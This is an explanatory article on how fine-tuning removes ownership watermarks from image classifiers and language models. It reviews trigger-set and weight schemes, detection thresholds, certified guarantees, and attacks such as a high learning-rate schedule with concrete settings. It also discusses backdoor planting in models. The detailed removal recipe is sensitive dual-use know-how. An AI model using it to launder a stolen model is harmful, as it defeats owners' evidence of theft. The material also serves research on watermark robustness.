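# Removing Watermarks from Machine-Learning Models by Fine-Tuning: What Attackers Need to Know and What Data They Need

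## What a model watermark is and what a thief must do

A model watermark is a hidden mark that the owner of a machine-learning model puts into it to recognise copies later. The mark does not prevent copying, but if the owner comes across a suspiciously good rival product, it can provide evidence that the rival took the model instead of building one. By then the thief has had time to alter the copy. The simplest way to do this is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the stolen model on more data, and it may erase the mark. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) proposed the first watermark for neural networks and identified fine-tuning as the most likely threat to it, since people often fine-tune models for reasons unrelated to watermarks.

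### From training to theft

Take a company that sells an image classifier: a program that receives a photograph and returns one of ten categories, such as automobile, bird or ship. To build it, the company gathers 50,000 photographs and pays people to attach a label, meaning the right category, to each. (CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny colour photographs on which researchers have run many of the experiments in this field, has exactly this many training images and categories.)

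The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them. A training program feeds in a small batch of photographs, compares the outputs with the labels, and measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would lower the loss, and moves each one a small step in the better direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. After many passes over the collection the loss is low, and the company measures test accuracy, the share of photographs outside the training collection that the classifier gets right. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the parameters of an existing model instead of random ones, so most of the training is already done.

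Everything the company paid for now sits in one file of parameters, which can leak. *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an IBM patent, lists malware and insider attacks as ways for a model to get out, after which a competitor can easily set up a plagiarised service. The owner sees only a web interface that takes photographs and returns categories. Good answers are weak evidence of theft, since two firms that train honestly on similar photographs end up with similar classifiers. Getting hold of the rival's file would not prove theft by itself either. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) points out that a little fine-tuning changes the parameters without affecting accuracy, so a simple checksum of the file no longer matches.

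Watermarking is possible because large networks usually have far more parameters than their task needs. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, compare this to the redundancy in a digital photograph, where small changes to the pixels can carry a hidden message that viewers don't notice. Very many parameter settings perform the task equally well, so the owner can pick one that also carries a mark. A thief can then look for another that performs as well without the mark.

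### Marks in the answers, marks in the parameters

Owners can put a watermark in a model's answers or in its parameters, and the choice determines what access they need to check it. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) still uses this division, separating "white-box" schemes, where the owner must inspect the suspect model's internals, from "black-box" schemes, where the owner only needs to query it.

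Adi and colleagues built the standard example of a watermark in a model's answers. They took 100 abstract images and gave each a random category, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour. These secret images and their labels form the trigger set. The team then trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, except that every batch of photographs also contained two trigger images. The finished classifier returned the preset label for all 100 trigger images, while an unmarked classifier did so for 7. The marked model scored 93.81% on ordinary test photographs and the unmarked one 93.42%, so a customer would not notice any loss of accuracy. Teaching the trigger set to an already trained classifier also worked, with 93.65% on the test photographs and all 100 triggers matched. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 images through the interface that customers use and counts the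 matches.

In *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, the study behind the IBM patent, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) proposed three other kinds of trigger image: ordinary training photographs with a secret addition such as a white square, photographs overlaid with secret random noise, and pictures of an unrelated subject, such as cars for an animal classifier. Within each scheme, all trigger images share one wrong label.

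A trigger set is evidence of ownership only if it existed before the dispute, because anyone can feed 100 unusual pictures into somebody else's model, write down the answers and present the list as a secret watermark. Adi and colleagues therefore have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels in advance. Like a sealed envelope, it hides its contents until the owner opens it, and the owner cannot change them. Once it is opened, anyone who sees the trigger images can retrain the model on them with different labels, so the basic version of the scheme suits a trusted judge better than a public demonstration.

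Uchida and colleagues' scheme is the standard weight watermark, a mark in the parameters. They wrote a 256-bit message into one layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Averaging over the layer's filters left 576 numbers to carry it. The secret key is a table of random numbers with 256 rows and 576 columns. To read bit number j, the owner multiplies each of the 576 numbers by the matching entry in row j and adds up the products; a sum of zero or more means 1, a negative sum means 0. To write the message, they added a term to the loss during training:

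total loss = E₀ + λ · E_R

Here E₀ is the ordinary loss on the photographs, E_R grows when the sums fall on the wrong side of zero, and λ (0.01 in their experiments) sets how much the message counts. Training lowers both losses together. The marked classifier got 7.97% of test photographs wrong and the unmarked one 8.04%. When the researchers instead edited the parameters of a finished model until all 256 bits read correctly, the error rose to 10.57%, which is why owners embed such marks during training. Capacity is also limited, and embedding 2,048 bits in a layer with only 1,152 numbers to hold them raised the error to 8.93%.

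Other schemes in this family read the message from activations, the intermediate results that the network computes for particular inputs. All of them require the suspect's parameters. Gu and colleagues consider this requirement a fatal flaw in practice, since a thief would normally keep the file private and offer the stolen model only as a service. The requirement is less of an obstacle if the suspect publishes the model for download or a court can order its disclosure.

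### How many matches make a copy

To check a suspect model, the owner measures its watermark accuracy, the share of the trigger set or hidden message that it still reproduces. A fresh copy of the owner's model scores 100%. A model trained independently of the owner's also scores above zero, so the owner needs a decision threshold, the watermark accuracy above which they may claim the model as theirs.

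With 100 trigger images and ten categories the arithmetic is short. The owner drew each label at random, so whatever an innocent model answers for a given image, that answer has a one in ten chance of agreeing with the draw. The expected score is 10 out of 100, and the 7 matches that Adi and colleagues got from their unmarked classifier fit this well. Scores scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The exact probability of reaching 20 comes from the binomial distribution:

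P(score ≥ 20) = Σ (k = 20 to 100) C(100, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.002

An owner who accuses everyone who scores 20 or more would wrongly accuse about one innocent party in 500. A threshold of 25 cuts that rate to about one in 76,000, and a threshold of 15 raises it to one in 14.

This calculation assumes nothing about how innocent models behave. A classifier that calls every abstract image a frog has the same odds of matching the owner's labels as one that guesses, because the randomness is in the owner's draw of the labels. The calculation does assume that this draw was fair. The sealed envelope proves the date of the trigger set, but a dishonest owner could still fill the set with labels that most classifiers would give anyway.

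Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) at the University of Waterloo measured thresholds directly in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of watermarking schemes. For each scheme they generated 100 random keys, tried them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models, fitted a normal curve to the scores and set the threshold that an innocent model would exceed 5% of the time. The threshold for Adi and colleagues' trigger sets was 15.04%, almost exactly what a normal curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3 gives. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, it fell to 0.66%. The threshold for Uchida and colleagues' weight watermark was 57.98%, since an innocent model gets each bit right half the time. Among the trigger sets, Zhang and colleagues' noise scheme had an unusually high threshold of 48.67%, probably because its trigger images all share one label. A model that happens to sort noisy pictures into that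 category matches every trigger image at once, so the matches are no longer independent. A 5% rate of false alarms is fine for comparing schemes but rather high for accusing a company of theft.

Some authors want a much stricter test. Adi and colleagues' formal scheme requires the suspect model to match the trigger set except for a fraction equal to the model's ordinary error rate. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, also puts the threshold close to 100%. This makes false accusations nearly impossible, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove. With an error rate of 6%, a copy has to match 94 of 100 triggers, so a thief has to spoil only 7 of them, compared with 81 when the threshold is 20. A report that fine-tuning "removed" a watermark therefore means little unless the threshold is known.

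### What the thief has to achieve

The thief wants a watermark accuracy below the threshold and a test accuracy almost as high as before. Lukas and colleagues count an attack as successful if the watermark accuracy drops below the threshold and the stealing loss is at most five percentage points, a rule that later sections will use. The stealing loss is the test accuracy lost between the marked model and the thief's cleaned version. If the marked classifier has a test accuracy of 93.65%, the cleaned copy must keep at least 88.65%. This allowance is generous, since the share of misclassified photographs could rise from 6.35% to 11.35%, and customers might well notice.

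Either goal is easy to meet alone. Setting every parameter to zero removes the mark but destroys the model, as Adi and colleagues note, and leaving the copy untouched preserves both its accuracy and its mark. No watermark can prevent a thief from meeting both goals by training a new model from random parameters, without using the stolen one, so a useful definition of an unremovable watermark has to exclude this. Adi and colleagues do so by limiting time. They count a mark as unremovable if nobody can remove it in much less time than honest training takes. They add that one could instead give the thief unlimited computing power and limit the supply of correct labels. These are different definitions of security, since a thief may be short of computing power, labelled data, or both.

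A thief with some labelled photographs can measure the model's test accuracy at any time, but can't measure its watermark accuracy, because the trigger set or key is secret. The threshold is usually secret too. A careful thief therefore has to change the model more than may be necessary, which lowers its test accuracy.

Boenisch distinguishes five kinds of attack on a watermark: detection, suppression, forging, overwriting and removal. In detection, the thief finds out that a mark is there, which doesn't change the model but helps the thief decide what to do next. Suppression leaves the mark in place and hides its effect, for instance with a filter that spots suspicious queries and changes the answers, or by letting several models stolen from different owners vote on each query. In forging, the thief produces a rival claim, such as a fake watermark that the model happens to satisfy, so that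 a court faces two apparent owners. Overwriting adds a new mark on top of the old one, which may survive. When Uchida and colleagues added a second 256-bit message, the original lost 30.9% of its bits in a layer with 576 numbers to hold it and 0.4% in a layer with 2,304. Even the damaged message matched the owner's far more closely than chance would explain. Removal alters the model until the mark is gone, whether by fine-tuning, by pruning (setting the smallest parameters to zero) or by other means.

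### What the thief knows and what data the thief has

According to Boenisch, whether removal succeeds usually depends on whether the thief knows that the model carries a watermark, knows which scheme the owner used, and has additional data for fine-tuning or retraining. A thief who doesn't suspect a watermark has no reason to try to remove it. A thief who knows the scheme but lacks the secret key, called an adaptive attacker, can target that scheme's particular weakness. A thief without suitable data cannot restore the accuracy lost in further training.

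Boenisch's review also ranks the thief's possible knowledge on a finer scale, from weak to strong: that a watermark exists, the model and its parameters, the scheme, some of the training data, and finally part of the watermark itself. Anyone who has stolen the model file already has the parameters. A thief who also has the trigger set can easily remove the watermark by retraining the model on that set with different labels. The open cases are those in between, where the thief has the file, some data, and perhaps a guess about the scheme.

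Boenisch singles out data as the most interesting of these conditions. Many published attacks assume a thief with plenty of data, but such a thief "might be less motivated to steal a model" if they could train one from scratch. Owners often make the same assumption when they test their own schemes. Adi and colleagues wanted a strong opponent, so they gave their imagined thief as many training examples as the owner, although a thief with that much data has the least reason to steal the model.

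Boenisch surveyed other people's work and ran no experiments, so the statement about what removal depends on is a generalisation from the literature. The remark about motive comes from Chen, Ding and colleagues (2021), whose paper *REFIT* describes a method for removing watermarks by fine-tuning. They assume it in order to justify studying a thief with little data. Lukas and colleagues make the same assumption when they give their attackers labels for at most a third of the data, on the grounds that anyone with more could train their own model. None of them tested the claim about motive by comparing the costs a real thief would face. Chen and colleagues also designed their method to work without knowledge of the watermarking scheme, which is in some tension with the idea that removal depends on such knowledge.

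Lukas and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data: labelled examples of the same kind as the owner's, unlabelled examples of that kind, and labelled examples of some other kind. Their prices differ greatly. Labels cost money, whereas a thief can download as many unlabelled pictures from the internet as they like, as Chen and colleagues note. The argument that a thief with enough data to remove a watermark would have no motive to steal the model holds only if cleaning a stolen model takes roughly as much expensive data as training a good one. If a small fraction of that data is enough, the main worry is a thief who could never have built the model alone.

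## Why further training can erase a watermark

A neural network that trains on something new tends to lose some of what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a watermark is badly exposed to it. During Adi and colleagues' training, the trigger images in every batch kept correcting the answers to the trigger set. In effect, the owner's training lowered a sum:

loss on photographs + loss on trigger images

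The owner trains the model to lower two losses, one for the ordinary task and one for the watermark. A thief who fine-tunes the copy on ordinary photographs lowers only the first. If a step happens to push the model's answer for an abstract trigger image from "automobile" towards "frog", the thief's loss doesn't measure the change, so later steps don't correct it. A watermark in the weights can be lost in the same way, because the thief's loss lacks E_R, the term that kept Uchida and colleagues' message in place. The thief doesn't need to have the trigger images or know that they exist.

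So nothing maintains the watermark during fine-tuning, but it fades only if the training also changes the parameters that carry it.

### When nothing pushes on the mark

The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter, that training follows. With the loss that most classifiers use, training pushes up the score of the correct category with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model already gives that category. For a photograph of a ship, an untrained model with ten categories gives "ship" a probability of about 0.1, so the push is 0.9. A finished classifier might give it 0.999, so the push is 0.001, or 900 times weaker. If a thief fine-tunes a stolen copy on photographs that resemble the owner's, the copy already fits most of them, so its parameters hardly change.

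The direction of the push matters as well. Write g_p for the gradient from the photographs, g_t for the gradient from the trigger images, θ for the angle between them and η for the learning rate. One step of fine-tuning on photographs then changes the loss on the trigger images by approximately

−η · |g_p| · |g_t| · cos θ + a remainder that grows with η²

If the angle between the gradients is below 90 degrees, the first term is negative and training on photographs strengthens the mark. At exactly 90 degrees the term is zero, and above 90 degrees it is positive and weakens the mark. The remainder can weaken the mark at any angle, but it is tiny when the learning rate is small. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in models that match pictures with text, derives a bound of this kind, under which fine-tuning on clean data does not weaken the trigger if the gradients are aligned and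 the learning rate is small enough. The bound covers a single step and holds only while the loss stays low, so it gives little assurance against a thief who takes large steps.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) works out the role of the angle exactly for a much simpler kind of model. In the smallest case, the model has two parameters, and the perfect solutions to each task form a straight line. Learning a new task moves the model from its place on the old line to the nearest point on the new one. The loss on the old task is then proportional to sin²θ · cos²θ, where θ is now the angle between the two lines. This loss is zero when the tasks are identical or at right angles, and greatest at 45 degrees. Forgetting comes from partial overlap, where the new task uses some of the same parameters as the old one but requires different values for them.

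An owner can try to exploit this by placing the mark in directions where training is unlikely to move the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a watermark of this kind for language models. The owner computes the gradient of one layer from a single batch of ordinary text and places the mark at right angles to it, which takes about a tenth of a second. The mark's signal changed very little during a run of ordinary fine-tuning. But one batch only approximates the gradients that a thief's own data will produce, so the method protects better against typical fine-tuning than against a determined opponent.

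A neural network can be made provably immune to further training by gradient descent. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that anyone can convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives identical answers and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever loss the thief chooses. The conversion uses error correction so that changing any single parameter doesn't affect the network's answers. The gradient is therefore always zero, and gradient descent makes no updates. This shows that neural networks don't necessarily forget when trained further. The method is less useful as a watermark, because a thief would soon notice that the loss never falls and could train a fresh model on the network's answers instead.

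### A parameter that only the watermark uses

Ordinary training programs also apply weight decay, which could wear a mark away. To keep the parameters small, it shrinks each one slightly towards zero at every step, whether or not the data gives a reason to. This suggests a simple theory of watermark removal, in which the mark sits in parameters that the photographs don't need and weight decay gradually shrinks them away.

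A toy model can test that theory. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a single parameter serves only the watermark and that clean photographs produce no gradient for it at all. With a weight decay of 0.0005, a common setting, each step multiplies the parameter by 1 − 0.0005η. After 10,000 steps the share left is

(1 − 0.0005η)^10,000

With a weight decay of 0.0005, decay alone leaves a weight at 99.5% of its original size after 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001, and at 78% at a rate of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, 10,000 steps are about 26 passes over the data in batches of 128. Shrinking the weights by a fifth might weaken a trigger-set watermark somewhat. It would not change Uchida and colleagues' message if the whole layer shrank by the same factor, because the sums that encode the message would keep their signs.

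Many training programs use momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. This helps the thief, because the usual setting of 0.9 makes decay about ten times stronger in the long run. The toy parameter then keeps 95% of its value at the lower learning rate and only 8% at the higher one. Decay alone could therefore erase a mark, but only if the thief trains for a long time and keeps the learning rate high throughout. Real attacks succeed much faster than that.

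Most of the damage must therefore come from changes to parameters that the watermark shares with the ordinary task. The same filters that pick out wheels and wings also produce the answers to the abstract images, so when the filters shift to suit new photographs, the trigger answers shift too. A large learning rate probably makes this worse, because the remainder in the formula above grows with the square of the rate, and because big steps move the model away from its well-fitted state, so that the loss rises and the photographs produce strong gradients again. This would fit the experimental finding that watermarks that survive a low learning rate often don't survive a higher one. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) reports that at a low learning rate of 0.001, the owner could still read a weight watermark in full after up to 100 passes over the data.

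### Unmarked models close by

If further training erases a watermark by disturbing the model's parameters, the next question is how much disturbance the watermark can survive. In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) changed a watermarked classifier's parameters in chosen directions and tested the model at each point. They measured distance relative to the size of the model's parameters, so a distance of 0.14 means that the change, as a vector, is 14% as long as the vector of all the parameters.

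The first direction came from fine-tuning the classifier on clean data for 40 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, which moved the classifier by 0.14. Its watermark accuracy fell to a low value, while its test accuracy stayed high. Over 40 steps at this rate, weight decay of 0.0005 would remove about 0.1% of the toy parameter, or at most 1% with momentum, so decay can't have erased this mark.

The second direction was the one that raises the loss on the trigger images fastest. Moving the model a distance of 0.03 in this direction brought watermark accuracy close to zero. A thief can't compute the direction without the trigger set, so this result shows only that unmarked models exist very near the marked one. Fine-tuning removed the watermark by a path nearly five times as long, but it required no knowledge of the mark. Gan and colleagues conclude that many models with good test accuracy and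 no watermark surround the marked one, so all kinds of removal attacks have a chance of reaching one.

*Cert-LAS* (2026) describes a similar contrast in tests of SleeperMark, a watermark for image generators. The mark withstood random parameter changes up to a size of about 0.009, but a change of 0.0003 in a deliberately harmful direction did significant damage. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between these cases, because the data determines the direction of the changes but that direction isn't chosen to damage the mark.

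### Guarantees up to a certain distance

If unmarked models lie near a marked model, its owner could try to adjust it so that every model within some distance keeps the watermark, and then prove that it does. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) does this for trigger sets. It guarantees a minimum watermark accuracy as long as the thief's total change to the parameters, measured as straight-line distance, stays below a stated limit.

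The proof needs an unusual way of reading the mark. The owner makes many copies of the suspect model, adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to the parameters of each, measures the watermark accuracy of every noisy copy and takes the median. Now suppose that the thief has moved the parameters by less than a distance ε. The noisy copies form a cloud around the model, and the thief has shifted the centre of the cloud. If ε is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the shifted cloud can't look very different from the original one. In symbols,

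median after the change ≥ the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile before the change

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. The owner sorts the noisy copies of the original model by watermark accuracy and looks up the score 16% of the way from the bottom. No change shorter than 1 can push the median below that score, whichever direction the thief picks. This covers even the worst direction that Gan and colleagues found.

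On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies, the guaranteed watermark accuracy was 100% at a distance of 0.6 for three kinds of trigger image. It fell to between 35% and 51% at a distance of 1, and to between 0% and 5% at 1.2. The method lowered test accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0% and doubled training time. The owner needs the suspect model's parameters to add the noise, so the guarantee doesn't extend to someone who can only send queries.

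Ordinary fine-tuning almost immediately moves a model outside the region where the watermark is guaranteed to survive. Bansal and colleagues measured how far the first pass over the data moves a CIFAR-10 classifier, and found a distance of 2.85 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 19.93 at 0.001. They estimate that a thief escapes the guarantee within 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass. They still call the guaranteed distance substantial and see no point in protecting the watermark beyond it, because a deliberately harmful change of length 1.8 can reduce test accuracy to 8.4%, which is worse than guessing. This argument is weak because it shows only that some models at distance 1.8 are useless, while a thief needs just one good model and fine-tuning routinely finds good ones ten times further away.

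Outside the guaranteed region, the evidence is mixed. After 50 passes of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001 on CIFAR-10, the owner measured 100% watermark accuracy when reading the mark with noise, but only 11% when querying the model directly, about what an innocent model would score. Gan and colleagues trained marks the same way, attacked them at a learning rate of 0.05, and checked them by queries alone. Watermark accuracy dropped to 27%, 10% and 0.1% for the three kinds of trigger image, compared with 57%, 19% and 28% for marks trained in the ordinary way. They also acknowledge a deeper problem with any limit on distance, including their own. A real thief has to preserve test accuracy and may change the parameters as far as that allows, but nobody knows how to express this condition in terms of the parameters.

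Newer work has put the distance into terms closer to what a thief does. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, mark models that control robots, and prove that the mark survives fine-tuning if

L · G · S < Δ/2

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps and G is the largest gradient size, so the parameters can move at most G · S. L is the most the detector's reading can change per unit change in the parameters, and Δ is the gap between the detector's readings for marked and unmarked models. The inequality shows why a watermark survives a short run with small updates. It is very cautious because it treats all steps as if they pointed the same way. The proof assumes plain gradient descent by someone who isn't working against the detector, and an owner can't know in advance what S and G will be in a thief's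 training.

### Guarantees against a thief who knows too little

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the thief has limited knowledge but can change the model's parameters by any amount. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a score for every token in its vocabulary at each step. In some models, the last layer also adds a fixed number, the bias, to each score. The owner adds a small random number to every bias and keeps the list of these numbers as the secret key. The marked model then uses some words slightly more often and others slightly less. The owner can detect the watermark in the parameters or, in favourable cases, in about 300 tokens of text.

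The proof treats the biases as a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each token in the vocabulary. Watermarking the model moves that point a certain distance in a random direction. A random step in n dimensions covers only about 1/√n of its length along any particular line, so a thief who doesn't know the direction has to change the biases by nearly √n times as much as the owner did to remove the watermark. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that factor is roughly 60, including the logarithm in the theorem but ignoring its constants, and a change that large would wreck the text.

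The theorem assumes that the thief's best guess at the original biases is the marked biases themselves, with normally distributed error. For detection from text, it also assumes that the thief alters only those biases and that the text is varied and of reasonable quality. The first part of the proof defines quality as closeness to the original biases, so the theorem still relies on a limit on distance from them.

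Fine-tuning fits poorly with nearly all of these assumptions. It usually changes many layers, not only the biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that a thief who removed the watermark this way could also learn a change to the biases that removes it, but they leave the proof to future work. The assumption about the thief's knowledge is even more vulnerable. The watermark consists of errors in how often the model expects each word, and training on ordinary text compares those expectations with how often each word occurs. Suitable text therefore gives a thief information about the watermark. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which excludes anyone who knows enough about good text to train their own model, but it means the guarantee is strongest against a thief without data.

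The guarantee is modest even when its assumptions hold. With random changes of standard deviation 0.3, the proof shows only that the owner misses at most a share exp(−0.3⁴ · T) of texts, where T is the number of distinct tokens. For T = 100 that is 44%, and most responses in the experiments had fewer than 100. The experiments used OPT, a family of older open-weight models, and attacked the mark with random noise on the biases and with word substitutions. The mark did well against the noise. At the strongest setting, noise twice the size of the mark reduced the text's quality score to zero, and the owner still recognised at least half of the texts.

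Other researchers have found problems with the design that are unrelated to the proof. Many open-weight models have no biases in the last layer, so an added set would be easy to find and remove, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) points out. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) object in *OpenStamp* that the mark favours the same words in every context, which makes it vulnerable to reverse engineering. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that existing marks for open-weight models do not survive common modifications.

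### Direction matters more than distance

OpenStamp changes a model's last layer so that the model favours certain words depending on the context. The owner keeps the unmarked original and checks a text by comparing how likely each model is to write it. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, November 2026) proves exactly how much of this evidence, for marks like OpenStamp's, a thief can destroy in the worst case by changing the scores that the model gives to its vocabulary. The paper measures a change by its span, the difference between the largest and the smallest adjustment to any token's score.

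In the worst direction, a span of about 0.4 is enough to halve the expected evidence. Fine-tuning two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, for 500 steps on ordinary web text produced spans of 10.4 and 9.0, more than twenty times that figure. As a result, the guarantee's upper limit on the share of texts the owner would miss was 100%, so it ruled nothing out. The limit was also 100% for the original models, so the bound is too loose to be useful yet, even without fine-tuning.

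The measurements are more informative than the guarantee. On Llama-2-7B, pruning 30% of the parameters in each layer produced a span of 7.9, not far below that of fine-tuning, yet the owner still recognised 90.8% of texts, compared with 94.8% before. Fine-tuning reduced the figure to 28.8%, and to 11.6% on Mistral-7B. Shekhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the changes in the scores. To a first approximation, the evidence changes by the covariance between the mark's adjustments to the scores and the thief's, so it falls when the thief's modification tends to lower the scores of words that the mark raised. For the fine-tuned Llama model, the predicted loss was 0.216 units of evidence per token, and the measured loss was 0.211.

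The same experiment supports the conclusion from the toy model. Shekhar and colleagues kept the layer that holds the mark fixed during fine-tuning, so neither decay nor the gradient could change it. The mark faded because the layers feeding into that layer had changed. The fine-tuned models predicted ordinary text slightly better than the marked ones had, so there was no sign of the quality loss that a thief is supposed to suffer. A text from the fine-tuned Llama model still scored higher than an unmarked text about 97% of the time, but it seldom passed the threshold that the owner had set to limit false alarms to 1%.

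## Why early tests found watermarks safe from fine-tuning

The teams that proposed the first watermarks fine-tuned their own marked models and reported that the marks survived. For trigger sets, this result depended heavily on the learning rate they chose.

### The first tests

Uchida and colleagues trained a marked classifier, then trained it again without the loss term that had written the message. The first test used CIFAR-10 for both rounds. The second used Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories, and then CIFAR-10, much as a customer might adapt a bought model to a new task. All 256 bits were still correct after both tests. The message loss E_R rose from 0.00048 to 0.00087 in the first test and from 0.006 to 0.016 in the second, but stayed far below the roughly 1.07 of an unmarked network. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a longer account of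 the same work, reports that 54% of the bits were wrong, however, when the team trained a new network from random parameters on the marked network's answers. Guessing would give about the same error rate.

Adi and colleagues tested four ways a thief might fine-tune a stolen model. The thief updates either every layer or only the output layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a score for each category. The thief also either starts from the owner's output layer or first replaces its weights with random numbers, as someone would do to make the model sort pictures into new categories. The harshest method randomizes the output layer and then updates every layer.

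Watermarks that the owner had trained in from the start kept roughly the same accuracy through all four fine-tuning methods. Watermarks that the owner had added to a finished classifier were weaker. On CIFAR-100, which has as many photographs as CIFAR-10 but a hundred categories, their accuracy dropped dramatically under the harshest method. Adi and colleagues reported this and used only watermarks trained in from the start in their remaining tests. The difference could help an owner in a dispute. When the team added a second trigger set to a watermarked model, as a thief might to claim it, and then fine-tuned the model, the original set survived and the accuracy of the added one fell sharply.

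Fine-tuning for a different task did more damage. After 20 passes over STL-10, a small collection of larger photographs, a CIFAR-10 classifier still matched 72 of its 100 triggers and a CIFAR-100 classifier matched 62. An ImageNet classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 matched 24. An unrelated model would score far lower, but all three results fail the same paper's strict ownership test. To get these numbers, the team also had to put the original output layer back on the fine-tuned model, which an owner could do in a real case only with the suspect's model file.

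According to Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues also concluded that their watermarks were robust, even against a thief who fine-tunes the whole model and has all of the owner's clean data.

Adi and colleagues trained their CIFAR classifiers at a learning rate of 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, and fine-tuned them at 0.001. That is a natural choice for someone who wants to improve a model without damaging it, but a thief wants to make the model lose its watermark.

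### Raising the learning rate

Chen and colleagues suspected that such small steps had barely changed the parameters. To check, they rebuilt Adi and colleagues' watermark on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, working from the original code, and fine-tuned all layers as before. They changed only the learning rate, which started at 0.00001 and doubled every 20 passes over the data. They say the original test ran for 20 passes.

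At a learning rate near 0.001, the rate in the original test, fine-tuning barely affected the watermark. The effect became noticeable at around 0.005, and lowering the watermark accuracy enough took an even higher rate. The curves were similar whether the attacker had a fifth of the training photographs or all of them.

Because one model went through all the rates in turn, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of step size from that of training length. It does show that longer training alone was not enough to remove the watermark. On this schedule the rate reaches 0.001 only after about 140 passes, seven times as many as in the original test, and the watermark was still there at that point.

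Each time the learning rate doubled, accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped and then climbed back over the next 20 passes. Watermark accuracy dropped too, but it kept falling. Each doubling therefore weakened the owner's watermark considerably, while the thief's model lost little of its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

For their attack, Chen and colleagues started the learning rate at 0.05 and cut it by 10% every 500 steps. One way to compare this schedule with the rate of 0.001 that Adi and colleagues used is to add up the learning rates over all steps, a sum that also appears in Sun and colleagues' bound on how far training can move the parameters. With 80% of CIFAR-10 in batches of 100, 20 passes take 8,000 steps. Over those steps, the rates add up to 8 at a constant 0.001 and to about 204 on Chen and colleagues' schedule, some 25 times as much. Even at the end of that schedule, the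 rate is still ten times the one Adi and colleagues used.

With 80% of the training data, the older fine-tuning procedures left watermark accuracy above 95%. The new schedule pushed it below the decision threshold, which was 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on CIFAR-100. (Chen and colleagues chose these values so that none of ten unmarked models would exceed them.) The cleaned models were also slightly more accurate than the marked ones:

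| Trigger set | Data | Test accuracy, marked | Test accuracy, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.63% | 93.93% |
| Adi and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 73.37% | 73.61% |
| Zhang and colleagues (overlaid text) | CIFAR-10 | 93.23% | 93.52% |
| Zhang and colleagues (overlaid text) | CIFAR-100 | 73.83% | 74.23% |

So the stealing loss was negative, and two other trigger-set schemes gave the same result. The accuracy gains were small, and a thief with only 20% of the data did lose accuracy, but a thief with 80% removed the watermark without losing any test accuracy.

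A comparison with fine-pruning also suggests that the learning rate matters. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that respond least to ordinary photographs, then fine-tunes the rest. With Chen and colleagues' learning-rate schedule, it did about as well as fine-tuning alone. For a thief with 80% of the data, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.20% with fine-pruning and 94.03% with fine-tuning alone. Pruning without fine-tuning did much worse, with 65% of the triggers still working when test accuracy had fallen to 90.72%.

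### Choosing a rate without seeing the mark

A thief can't measure watermark accuracy as Chen and colleagues did, but they argue that accuracy on ordinary photographs is enough to choose a learning rate. The starting rate should be high enough that accuracy drops considerably within the first few steps, which indicates that the parameters have moved well away from the owner's values. Accuracy should then recover as training settles. If the final model is not much different from one trained from scratch, the rate was too high, and the thief has gained little from stealing the model.

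The best starting learning rate ranged from 0.003 to 0.15, depending on the scheme and the data. A cautious thief can err on the high side, and 0.05 worked reasonably well in every setting tested. Finding the best rate takes a trigger set to check which runs have removed the watermark, so a thief without one would probably get a little less accuracy than the published results.

The drop in accuracy also shows only that the parameters moved, and a watermark could survive that. Uchida and colleagues' message may be an example. When they wrote a message into an already trained network, they restarted training at a learning rate of 0.1, after the first round had ended at 0.0008. They don't state the rate they used to test whether a message survives fine-tuning, but if it was also 0.1, the message survived a rate twice as high as the one that erased the trigger sets. Chen and colleagues' explanation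 covers trigger sets and doesn't apply to this kind of watermark.

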